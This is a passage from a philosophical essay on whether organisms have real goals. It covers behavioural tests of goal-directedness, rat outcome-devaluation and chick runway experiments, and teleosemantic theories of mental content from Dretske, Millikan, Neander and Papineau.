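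If the ship drops a louder decoy, the torpedo heads for the decoy, and the navy that fired it says that it missed. But if its end was to reach the source of the sound, it succeeded. As long as ships were the only loud things in the water, its behaviour was consistent with seeking ships and with seeking sound. Likewise, if the sugar were replaced with a chemical that binds to the same receptors but can't feed the bacterium, the bacterium would climb that gradient just as well. Its behaviour therefore leaves open whether it is directed at sugar, at nourishment or at whatever binds to its receptors. The frog that snaps at small dark pellets as readily as at flies is a famous case of this kind.

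Okasha thinks the basic problem with defining goals by behaviour is that what a system does is compatible with many goals. He discusses plankton that rise and sink with the daylight. Larry Wright said that their goal is to stay in light of constant intensity, while the function of the movement is to keep up their oxygen supply. Okasha replies that the benefit is probably avoiding predators, but he accepts that what an animal responds to may differ from what it gains. Behavioural tests for goals also have trouble with ends that no longer exist. For example, a salmon may swim toward the stream where it hatched even though the stream has since dried up.

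### Weak tests or common ends

One could conclude from the torpedo and the thermostat either that the tests are too weak or that directedness is common. Okasha suggests that the tests may not identify any single natural kind. A tadpole becoming a frog, a body keeping its temperature and a salmon finding its stream all reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but a biologist can't learn anything about how the others work by studying one of them. Perhaps people group them together only because each looks like something a person with a goal might do or design. If so, Okasha says, people project goal-directedness into nature rather than discovering it there.

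He needs a further step to reach that conclusion. Things that weigh more than a cow don't form a natural kind either, and people may group them for their own reasons, but whether a boulder weighs more than a cow doesn't depend on anybody. Likewise, a cell drifts up the gradient and compensates when knocked off course, whether or not it has much in common with a tadpole.

The tests are also too strict in one respect. Okasha points out that people who have a goal often give it up or change their minds, so their behaviour isn't persistent. He thinks the best hope for someone who believes in real goals is to look inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. This state need not be conscious. But this approach gives odd results, since a thermostat's setting is a fairly good candidate for such a state, while the bacterium seems to keep track only of how much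 sugar there was a few seconds ago.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, explain that Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea look outside the system, to fields, which are physical structures spread out in space with a value at each point. A sugar gradient is one such field. It exists while the cell is swimming, so nothing in the future has to guide the cell, and it extends well beyond the cell, so the cell can wander and still be influenced by it. Gravity is also a field, so on this approach it is hard to see why the ball should not count as slightly goal directed.

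The better conclusion is that directedness of this kind is common and comes in degrees. It consists in how a thing's movements depend on its surroundings, and projectivists have no good reason to deny it. If "directed at an end" in premise 3 means only this, the animal reply succeeds, but torpedoes are then directed at ends too. A projectivist can then say that an end is something more definite. When the watcher says that the rat crosses the box in order to eat, she means that the crossing is for eating, and not just for reaching whatever smells like food. The rat's persistence and plasticity rule out wearing down its claws or warming its muscles as the end of the crossing, but they don't settle whether the end is eating or reaching the smell.

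### Whether goal-directedness explains anything in biology

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*), reject talk of goals in most of biology for a different reason. They criticise biologists and philosophers who credit every organism with agency, a capacity for goal-directed and self-determining activity that does not require a nervous system. They argue that this capacity explains nothing. When a cut heals, biologists can describe the signals that start clotting, inflammation and the growth of new skin, and natural selection explains why these processes work as well as they do. Adding that the organism has the goal of healing predicts nothing further and doesn't help explain why some wounds fail to heal.

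They also ask what could count as evidence for a goal apart from the outcome itself, and whether a stem cell that fails to develop and dies had dying as its goal. They think persistence and plasticity don't help, because death and staying near the ground would then count as goals too. Animals tend to die whatever state they start in, and tend to stay near the ground however often they leave it. They distinguish goal-directedness that is adaptation by natural selection from goal-directedness that involves mental representation, which belongs only to some animals with complex nervous systems. They see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that requires the word "agency".

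In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism or selection. He understands agency as one of the things that mechanisms and selection produce. Nobody objects to the word "photosynthesis" because chemists can describe each step without it. Hunger still needs to be studied too, because natural selection explains why animals get hungry, but not what hunger is like in the brain or what a hungry animal will do next. Similarly, we can't predict how a particular chase will go just from knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares.

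Ball is right that a thing's evolutionary origin doesn't conflict with its present nature. His point about the chase supports him less, because knowing that the fox's goal is to catch the hare doesn't let us predict which way it will turn either. We would also need to know about the fox's eyes, its legs and the ground. Ball also says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium as truly as a fox pursues a hare. But phages can't swim and generally reach bacteria by drifting into them. A white blood cell that crawls after a bacterium would have been a better example. The mistake shows how easily someone used to looking for pursuit can see it where there is only diffusion.

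Bourrat and Barron take a position between the two sides. They allow goals to any system that can maintain itself and reproduce, but only in a weak sense that lets physics and chemistry explain, in principle, everything the system does. They defend explanations that mention goals mainly because such explanations are short and suggest what to investigate. These explanations can also mislead. Biologists once thought that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, and so overlooked how far the workers control her. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, sets a higher standard, requiring a scientific account of agency to show that agency is necessary for explanation. If DiFrisco and Gawne are right about the cut, agency doesn't meet that standard in that case.

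The argument from anim behaviour doesn't need ends to explain anything. A rat's movement could be directed at food even if a full account of its nerves and ancestry explained every step. Similarly, a town may have a prime number of inhabitants whether or not anybody has counted them, even if this explains nothing. DiFrisco and Gawne say that bacteria's tendency to reach sugar is an adaptation. An end that consists in an adaptation would be reducible but still genuine.

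Their question about evidence is a greater threat, because projectivists ask the same thing: what settles which outcome is the end? They think that only natural selection could settle it for organisms without minds. Some insects, for example, lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently because these look like water. If we consider only what the insects do, any shiny horizontal surface will count as their end. But the behaviour evolved for laying eggs in water, and by that standard an insect that lays them on a bonnet has failed. Selection therefore provides the distinction between success and failure that the tests lack, as the backwards thermostat showed.

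DiFrisco and Gawne accept only people's reports of what they are thinking as evidence of goals unrelated to survival or reproduction. This is too strict. A rat can't say what it wants, but an experimenter can change how much the rat values a food and see whether it still crosses the box to reach the food.

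## What experiments show about whether animals want the food they seek

A rat that crosses a box to a dish may want the food in it, but there are simpler explanations. The smell might trigger the walk as a reflex. Or the rat might have learned to associate the dish with food, and approach it as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food, with no idea of what approaching would achieve. As Paul and Mendl point out in *Animal emotion* (2018), nearly all animals that can move approach some things and withdraw from others, and even roundworms do so by smell. Hens run faster toward better food, but that doesn't settle whether they want it, because reflexes also vary in strength.

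Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, force-fed chicks from hatching, so that no chick had ever walked up to food and eaten it. They also paired the lighting of a small key with food, water or sand. Chicks that got food or water with the light approached the key and made feeding or drinking movements at it, while chicks that got sand did not. The chicks can't have learned that approaching things brings food, because for them it never had.

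The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson therefore proposed a stricter standard in 1990. They held that we should explain an animal's action by its mental states only if there is experimental evidence that the animal acts because it wants some outcome and believes the action will bring it about. If so, the action should change when the experimenter changes either what the action leads to or how much the animal values the outcome.

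### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

An experiment in *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) bears on the first criterion. Hershberger put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. For 20 of them, a machine moved the cup in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so a chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. If the cup was 30 centimetres away and the chick walked 10 centimetres toward it, the cup moved 20 centimetres and the gap grew to 40. If the chick walked 10 centimetres the other way, the gap shrank to 20. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking toward it, though they had to walk 60 centimetres to reach a cup 30 centimetres away.

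Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. For half of each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it. The chicks that could walk toward the cup reached it in 99 per cent of trials when the cup moved alone and in 94 per cent when everything moved. Those that had to walk away from it reached it in only 35 and 22 per cent of trials, respectively. Most chased the cup down the runway, some so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day Hershberger also switched the machine off, and every group then reached the cup in at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks that had failed were not weak or uninterested in food.

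If a chick walks toward food because it believes that doing so will get it there, a hundred trials should give it some reason to change its mind. Yet half of the chicks for which everything moved never learned to reach the cup reliably, even from less than eight centimetres away. Those for which only the cup moved improved at first, by heading for a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them. Later they went back to chasing the cup, although walking away from it had brought them food, which suggests that they didn't approach it because of such a belief. They may still have wanted the food. Hershberger described them as having intentions. He thought that a chick could choose which object to bring closer, but that its muscles then carried out the choice automatically, in a way that works only in a normal world. On his account the chicks failed because they had no control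 over the means, much as someone driving a car with reversed steering may end up in a ditch while wanting to stay on the road.

One of the chicks for which everything moved did learn to cope. It stood sideways with its head up, facing the wall, and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape above the cup was in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. This routine worked as long as the chick didn't look at the food, and it succeeded in 54 of the chick's last 60 trials. Whenever the chick lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away like the others.

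Hershberger reports that some of the other chicks, less than two weeks old, walked away from the cup "with an air of nonchalance" and pecked at the wall with pretended interest before turning round and lunging. He also gave a more modest explanation, that the glitter tape and the cup each attracted the chicks and they turned back to the cup too early. Even an experimenter using photocells and a stopwatch may mistake an animal's indecision for scheming.

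### Allen and Bekoff's objections

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff thought that Heyes and Dickinson were too quick to deny beliefs to such animals. A chick that reaches the cup in 30 per cent of its trials does sometimes get food, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, replied with the record of a single pigeon. The pigeon pecked at a light because food had always followed it. The experimenters then withheld the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecked. With no food following the light, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

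The pigeon returned to pecking after it had got food by *not* pecking. If it pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, this experience should have weakened the belief. The reply is convincing about pecking, but the pigeon might still have wanted food and expected it when the light came on.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that nobody can test a belief in isolation, and that the tests neglect an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. A hunting animal may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee a "cognitive map" of the area around its hive. Perhaps these are genuine mental states even if the animal's behaviour fails the tests. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that a failed test may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. But they argued that behaviour suited to an animal's normal surroundings could result from natural selection without any reasoning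 by the animal. To find out, an experimenter has to put the animal where its usual behaviour no longer works. Otherwise, they said, people will end up attributing beliefs and desires to anything, including sunflowers that turn to the light.

This seems right as advice about evidence. It would be too strict as a condition for having desires at all, because desires can cause behaviour that isn't a sensible way of satisfying them. The climber whose hands slipped because he wished to be rid of his companion had a desire, but a test of whether he loosened his hold in order to satisfy it would have been negative.

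### Making the food worthless

Rats pressing levers do much better than chicks chasing cups. The main test of whether they want what they press for is outcome devaluation, which Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes in three steps:

1. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Separately from any lever pressing, the experimenter gives it pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it develops an aversion to them. Rats in a control group get the same pellets and the same injections, but on different days.
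3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets come.

Rats that have learned to dislike the pellets press less than the control rats. Illness can't have punished the pressing, because the rats aren't pressing when they become ill in the second step. The third step withholds pellets because a rat that received one during the test could learn then that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

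If each pellet had merely strengthened a tendency to press in that box, the illness would not have changed that tendency, and both groups would have pressed equally. Edward Thorndike's old and influential theory of learning was of this kind, so by itself it can't explain the difference.

A rat might also press less because it feels generally unwell or has lost its appetite. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a version of the experiment that controls for this. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much as it likes of one of these, and offers it the lever and the chain together, with no rewards. The rat tends to do less of the action that used to bring the food it has just had its fill of, whereas a general loss of appetite would reduce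 both actions.

Contingency degradation tests the belief instead. After the rat has learned to press, the experimenter also delivers pellets when it hasn't pressed. Suppose a press has a one-in-twenty chance of bringing a pellet within the next second, and a second without a press now has the same chance. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. The rat then presses less. If pellets only strengthened whatever came before them, it should have kept pressing.

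One can put the two tests together by treating the worth of pressing, roughly, as

worth of pressing = (how much pressing raises the chance of a pellet) × (value of a pellet).

Degradation removes the link between pressing and getting food, and devaluation lowers the food's value to the rat, for example by making the rat ill after it eats a pellet. If the rat presses less in both cases, its pressing depends on something in the rat that corresponds to the link and something that corresponds to the value. This is far better evidence that the rat wants the food than an observer's impression that it looks eager, because observers also see purpose in moving triangles, which have no such internal states.

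### Hunger and the value of food

A rat usually doesn't press less for food as soon as it stops being hungry. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) reviews experiments in which hungry rats learned to press for food and were then tested after eating their fill. They pressed as much as before, unless they had already eaten that food on a full stomach. Similarly, rats that learned to press when they weren't hungry did not press more when hungry until they had eaten the food while hungry.

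Bernard Balleine reported this in 1992, and he and Dickinson call the process incentive learning. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), they argue that hunger doesn't act directly on an action like pressing, and that an animal has to learn by experience what a food is worth to it in each state. In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry. The rats favoured the action that had produced the solution only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson gave this as their example of how a test can mislead, since an experimenter who didn't know about incentive learning would have concluded that thirsty rats had no desire that could affect their pressing.

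*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares Balleine's experiment with one in which rats learned to associate a signal with water they disliked, which was about as salty as the Dead Sea. When the experimenters then gave the rats a strong need for salt, the signal attracted them at once, before they had tasted the water in that condition. A conditioned approach to a signal can therefore change as soon as bodily need changes, while lever pressing changes only after further learning.

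The best evidence that rats want food comes from lever pressing, which at first does not depend on whether they are hungry. This is a problem for anyone who takes a hungry rat walking to a dish as the model case of desire. The walk looks more purposeful than lever pressing and may respond more directly to hunger, but it may also be a conditioned response like those Woodruff and Starr produced in chicks. Nothing described so far shows that it depends on a belief about what walking achieves.

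Kent Berridge's rats hurried to food they gave no sign of enjoying. Burton and Balleine define Berridge's "wanting" as a conditioned response to a signal. They think goal-directed action depends on the animal's emotional response to the food when it ate it. If they are right, lever pressing gives some support to a theory on which desire requires pleasure, because a rat's past enjoyment of a food would explain why it now works for that food. But the experiments don't show that the rat enjoys the thought of the food while it presses the lever.

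### Habits

Rats extensively trained to press a lever for food pellets may keep pressing after the pellets have become disgusting to them, even though they refuse the pellets when offered them. Psychologists call this a habit and usually explain it as a direct connection between a situation and a response. On this account, the lever or the box triggers the pressing, and the pellet no longer influences it.

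Whether a habit forms depends on more than the amount of training. In some procedures, Bouton says, habits form after about 360 rewarded presses. He and his colleagues trained other rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on, and after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses these rats still pressed less when the pellets had become aversive. In that experiment, rats got pellets during only half of the tones. When rats got at least one pellet during every tone, they formed a habit, although they received the same total number of rewards as rats rewarded in half the tones. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once its result is predictable. But when the signal was a lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not the reward was predictable, and he says he can't fully explain why.

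Habits aren't permanent either. Moving the rat to a different box or giving it an unexpected reward can make its pressing depend on the value of the food again. Bouton concludes that the habit suppresses what the rat had learned about the outcome without erasing it.

An action is classed as a habit if devaluing the food doesn't change it, so an experimenter who doesn't devalue the food enough may see a habit where there isn't one. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues gave rats extra training and then let them eat the pellets when they weren't hungry. At first this had no reliable effect on the rats' lever pressing, but it did in a final experiment, where the rats ate more of the pellets while not hungry. The rats had seemed indifferent to the food's value partly because they hadn't learned its new value thoroughly enough.

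An animal's movements alone don't show whether it is acting on a desire. Two rats may press the same lever at the same rate for the same pellets, one because it wants them and the other out of habit when it sees the lever. An observer couldn't tell which was which until the pellets lost their value. The second rat's pressing still has the selected function of bringing pellets. So if a selected function is enough for an end, both rats have one, but only the first has an end that comes from wanting something.

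### Jays that store breakfast and a wasp that repeats itself

Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007) let jays spend some mornings in a compartment where they always got breakfast and others in one where they never did. One evening they gave the birds pine nuts, which the jays could hide in either compartment. The jays hid more in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, one compartment offered peanuts for breakfast and the other dog biscuits, and the jays tended to store in each compartment the food it didn't offer.

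The jays had not been able to store food there before, so they can't have learned to do it from earlier success. They may have come to associate the first compartment with hunger, and hunger may make jays hide food. That doesn't explain the second experiment, where the jays got breakfast in both compartments, though a built-in tendency to spread each kind of food around might. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007) fed jays one food until they were tired of it and then let them store food. At first the birds stored what they preferred at the time. After they had learned that they would be tired of a different food by the time they came back, they stored what they would want then, so present need can't be all that moves them.

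Philosophers have used the digger wasp *Sphex* to argue the opposite about insects. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the mouth of her burrow, leaves it there, and goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving one wasp's cricket forty times. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is completely mechanical.

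In *The Sphex story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) reviewed the original reports and found that endless repetition was never typical. Fabre himself found wasps in another colony that took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later studies had similarly mixed results, and Keijzer argues that checking the burrow again may be a sensible reaction to a disturbance. Digger wasps can also learn. Timberlake (2001) recounts how Niko Tinbergen moved the landmarks surrounding wasps' nests while the wasps were out hunting, which showed that a wasp memorises her burrow's position relative to the landmarks before she leaves.

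None of this shows that the wasp wants to get her cricket underground, because none of the studies changed what the cricket was worth to her. But for decades people underestimated the wasp's mind by repeating this story, even though they knew the dangers of overestimating the minds of insects.

### Bennett on when goals explain

The wasp story raises the question of what would make an explanation by goals better than one by mechanism, if every movement has a mechanism. Jonathan Bennett, who thought Spinoza's principles ruled out human purposes, worked for years on how to justify attributing goals to animals. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he argues that explaining behaviour by goals is legitimate only if it unifies behaviour that no single mechanism covers. One rule covers all of a thermostat's switching: it closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Adding that the thermostat wants the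 room to be at 68 explains nothing more, and Bennett thinks it is false. Similarly, if a chameleon's tongue shoots out whenever a fly's image has a certain size and position, then the chameleon doesn't catch flies because it wants to eat them, at least in Bennett's sense.

A wolf looking for food, by contrast, runs, digs, swims or lies still, and it responds to many sights, sounds and smells. These movements and stimuli may have nothing in common except that each stimulus is evidence that some action will bring food, and the wolf takes that action. If so, only an explanation in terms of goals captures the pattern. Bennett thinks such explanations are justified to varying degrees. Between behaviour with a single mechanism and behaviour with thousands, he sees many cases in which talk of goals is "permissible but not very good".

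Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, describes a test for this. Suppose an animal makes certain movements whenever it smells a leopard, and these usually get it away. The test is to give it evidence of leopards without the smell, in a place where those movements won't help. If it still does something that gets it away from leopards, either at once or after a few trials, its behaviour no longer fits the rule about smells and muscles but still fits the one about leopards. Outcome devaluation is a test of the same sort. "In this box, the rat presses" was true of every rat before the illness but is false of some afterwards, whereas "the rat does what has brought food it likes" is true throughout. But a rat with one lever behaves in less varied ways than a wolf, and a mechanism with a few extra parts might account for everything it does.

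His theory also addresses the suspicion that goals are only convenient for people who don't know the physiology. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, compares two people predicting what an animal will do when a predator appears, each of whom can predict something the other can't. A physiologist with nearly complete knowledge of the animal's brain predicts that it will move toward a tree and make climbing movements, but her prediction is too approximate to say whether it will hold on tightly enough to escape. Someone who knows only what the animal wants can predict that it will do something likely to save it, though not whether it will climb or lie still.

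This shows that attributing goals can be useful even to the well informed, but a projectivist will notice that Bennett appeals to what interests us. He answers part of this worry in reply to Donald Davidson, who took him to mean that an animal would lose its goals when somebody discovered the mechanism. Bennett says his condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anybody knows of it, so whether an animal meets it doesn't depend on observers. It is less clear why meeting the condition should matter so much. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still catch them on purpose, and Bennett replied that he would think worse of his theory if it allowed this. A thermostat with a thousand redundant circuits might also meet the condition, but it would be odd if the extra circuits made it want the room warmer.

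In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) says that when two explanations predict different behaviour, one should find out what the animal does rather than always prefer the simpler explanation. The advice to expect the simpler one to be right is good on this planet, because most minds here happen to be fairly simple, but there could be planets where it was bad.

### What a rat's pressing is for

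If a rat passes both of Heyes and Dickinson's tests, there is good reason to say it wants the pellets. It presses the lever because pressing brings them and because it values them, and it would press less if either changed. A counter attached to the lever would record the difference between the two groups of rats even with nobody in the room. A critic can still say that "wants" is a human word and that the rat's state may be very unlike a person's. But it is implausible that the connection between the pressing and the pellets exists only in the watcher's imagination, because experimenters have changed both whether pressing brings pellets and how much the rats value them, and the rats' behaviour has changed accordingly.

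Passing the tests isn't enough to show desire, though. Mannella and colleagues describe a proposal to model habits and goal-directed behaviour with two kinds of learning program. The first kind keeps a running score for each action and updates it only when it performs that action. The second stores what each action leads to and what that result is currently worth, and multiplies them to choose an action. A program of the second kind, only a few lines long, would pass both tests, but hardly anyone would say that it wants pellets. This doesn't refute Heyes and Dickinson, who claimed only that their criteria were useful in practice, not that they had logical force. But it means that whether the rat has a desire also depends on other facts about it, such as whether it enjoys food, or whether food drives its learning in the way that some theories of desire require.

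The results also narrow down what the rat's end could be, but don't settle what it is. If its end were to reach whatever smells like food, making the pellets disgusting would not change its pressing, since they smell as they did before. But the rat might be pressing for the taste, for the relief of hunger or for nourishment. Burton and Balleine mention that rats come to prefer a taste if experimenters pair it with nutrients delivered straight into the gut. That explains why rats like the tastes they do, and may be a reason to say that the liking is *for* nourishment, as a heart is for pumping. It doesn't show that a rat presses the lever in order to get nourishment. The rat would keep pressing, at least for a while, for a pellet that tasted the same but contained no nutrients.

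People's purposes can be indefinite too. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, imagines someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. She may not know whether she is running to get there in time or to make the driver see her and wait. Butterfill thinks that rats, dogs and infants act purposively in this way, fitting their actions to their goals without considering why those actions are reasonable. If he is right, rats' inability to reflect on their reasons doesn't show that they lack ends.

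The devaluation experiments support the presupposition argument more than they support the animal reply. The animal reply doesn't depend on what goes on in an animal's mind, whereas the experiments are evidence of an end only where there is something like a belief and a desire. The presupposition argument began with people. A critic who accepts that human desires are directed at ends now has experimental grounds for saying the same of at least some rats, but not yet of a chick that chases its food down a runway or a bacterium that swims toward sugar.

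## Mental content explained by biological function

If a rat presses a lever less once the pellets it delivers have become disgusting, some state of its brain depends on how much the rat values the pellets. Accounts of action like Davidson's assume that this state is about pellets, and identify the rat's end accordingly. But the state consists of cells firing, and a theory of mental content has to explain why that firing is about pellets rather than about levers or nothing at all. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain this by biological function.

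A teleosemanticist can accept most of the presupposition argument. Its second premise is that desires and other intentional states are directed at ends, and on teleosemantic theories there would be no desires or beliefs if nothing in an animal's body were for anything. These ends are selected functions, which a trait can get from natural selection or learning without any mind being involved. So nature contains ends, as the argument concludes, but ordinary causes produced them. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the aim as showing how a wholly physical agent's inner states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact".

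A regress similar to the regress of projectors arises if a sign means something because somebody interprets it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, notes that if interpreting a sign is having a thought about what it means, that thought needs a meaning too, and explaining its meaning by a further interpretation starts a regress. Papineau stops the regress by treating interpretation as a way of acting. Vervet monkeys in Kenya run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third, which are appropriate responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. A monkey interprets the second call as meaning an eagle just by responding in a way appropriate to an eagle, and a state of its visual system can mean an eagle in the same way, by guiding its muscles.

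### How functions make mistakes possible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes an influential definition of function that the philosopher Karen Neander gave in 1991. On her definition, an item in an organism has the function of doing whatever earlier items of its type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces such items. Inclusive fitness covers an organism's own reproduction and its effect on the reproduction of its relatives. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals to survive and led selection to favour the genes for hearts, so only the pumping is a function.

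Because the definition refers to the history of a type, an individual of that type can have a function that it doesn't perform, or even one that it can't. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A trait can also lose a function. The ancestors of penguins flew, but a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, so some philosophers define a trait's function by recent selection.

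Without functions, it is hard to explain how a belief can be mistaken. Suppose a belief is about whatever causes it. Joan sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. Since small foxes can cause this belief, it must be about cats or small foxes, so Joan is right. Any cause that might have made her belief false becomes part of what it is about. David Papineau (1993) explains in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that desires raise the same difficulty, because they have unintended results as well as the intended one. If a desire were for whatever it brought about, a man who got food poisoning from an oyster would have wanted food poisoning.

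Fred Dretske first tried to explain content by a strict kind of information, on which one state indicates another only if, given certain background conditions, the first makes the second certain. A state therefore can't indicate something that isn't there. Dretske proposed that to represent something is to have the function of indicating it. A state can have that function and fail to perform it, so it can misrepresent. This appeal to function supplies what Rosenberg's talk of misinformation lacked.

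A function need not be performed often. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but their function is still to fertilise eggs. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the monkeys' eagle calls. Looking up needlessly does a monkey very little harm, while missing an eagle may get it killed, so selection could favour a system that was usually wrong. The calls would still mean an eagle, because they help only when there is one.

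### Bacteria that follow a magnet

Dretske thought he might have found "nature's way of making a mistake" in ocean bacteria that can't live where there is much oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, following the field toward magnetic north takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. The magnetosomes seem to have misrepresented where the oxygen was.

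Dretske then saw another way to describe the magnetosomes' function. They respond to the distant sediment only by responding to the magnetic field right beside them, so selection for one response was also selection for the other. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local field, they worked perfectly, and the bacteria died without misrepresenting anything. Adding a second detector doesn't solve the problem. If the bacteria could also sense dim light, their inner state might have the function of indicating either magnetic north or dim light.

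It would not matter much if bacteria represented nothing, but the same problem arises for people. A woman responds to a chair across the room through the light that reaches her eyes, yet she sees the chair and tries to sit on it. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearby causes could be what it represents instead. Critics doubt that this works. The requirement also implies that an animal couldn't misperceive anything through an innate system that doesn't learn, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the requirement as a general one.

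Ruth Millikan begins with what an organism does with a signal. Bacteria with magnetosomes, which act as internal magnets, benefited from moving into water with little oxygen, regardless of the magnetic field's direction. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* conclude that, on her account, magnetosomes direct bacteria away from oxygen, not toward the north. A bacterium that follows a bar magnet upward into oxygen-rich water has therefore made a mistake.

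### What a frog's signal represents

The frog that snaps at small dark pellets as readily as at flies raises a similar question. Millikan's theory gives an answer in four steps:

1. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue uses the signal.
2. The function of that mechanism is to feed the frog, because such mechanisms spread by feeding earlier frogs.
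3. When they did feed those frogs, the signal occurred at a time and place at which there was food, and this is part of the explanation of how snapping produced a meal.
4. So a signal of this kind represents that there is frog food at a certain place and time.

On this account, a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet but not when it catches an edible beetle, because earlier frogs needed food, whether or not it was a fly.

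Neander reached a different answer by asking what the visual system was selected to respond to. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. Size, darkness and movement all affected the visual systems of earlier frogs, but nutritional value never did, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. So the signal represents that something small, dark and moving is there. To rule out the light reaching the eye as what the signal represents, Neander added that the system responded to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. On her account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but a frog with a damaged brain does when it snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own leg.

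Millikan's theory seems to make the content too specific. Earlier frogs didn't benefit from catching an infected fly, or a healthy one with a crow beside it, so perhaps the signal represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of producing signals only when they are absent. This is plausible, but it makes content depend partly on what the visual system can detect, which was Neander's starting point. Neander's theory covers only perception, because thoughts about the future, for example, aren't caused by what they represent.

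Nicholas Agar combined these two answers, saying that the signal represents small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez held that it represents something like a fly, because being a fly explains why darkness, movement and food value so often go together. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that none of the existing solutions works and offers one that depends on how functions explain.

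The number of answers to what the frog's signal represents might suggest that no answer is correct. Jerry Fodor argued that if flies and small, dark, moving things always coincided where frogs live, one could equally well say that the frog's detector was for finding either. If what the signal represents depends on which description an observer chooses, then the frog's mental content comes from observers after all.

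But Millikan and Neander agree about the frog's history. Tongue mechanisms spread because they fed frogs, and visual systems spread because they responded to small, dark, moving things that were often food. Both claims would be true even if nobody had ever studied a frog. Millikan and Neander disagree about which of these facts settles what the signal represents, and perhaps neither settles it completely. Karl Bergman accepts some indeterminacy of this kind and compares it to vagueness, and Dennett also thinks it is harmless. Vague content could still be real, just as a mountain may have no exact edge but exist independently of people.

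### Papineau's account of desire

It is doubtful that frogs want anything. Papineau begins with creatures that have both beliefs and desires, and he explains desires first. His reason is that functions are always effects, and beliefs have no particular effects of their own. The belief that there is food in the fridge may lead a hungry person to open it, a dieter to stay out of the kitchen and someone who is about to defrost the fridge to empty it. A desire, by contrast, does tend to produce a particular result. His theory therefore has two parts:

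- A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect for which selection favoured that desire, or favoured the ability to form desires of that type.
- A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it acts with.

Suppose Nora is hungry. Natural selection preserved hunger because it led her ancestors to eat, so eating is what would satisfy it. Her hunger combines with another state to send her to the fridge. Going there will get her something to eat if there is food in the fridge, so the second state is the belief that there is food in the fridge. She may have this belief only because she remembers leftovers that her flatmate has since eaten. The belief is then false, but it is still about food in the fridge, because its content depends on how it makes her act, not on what caused it.

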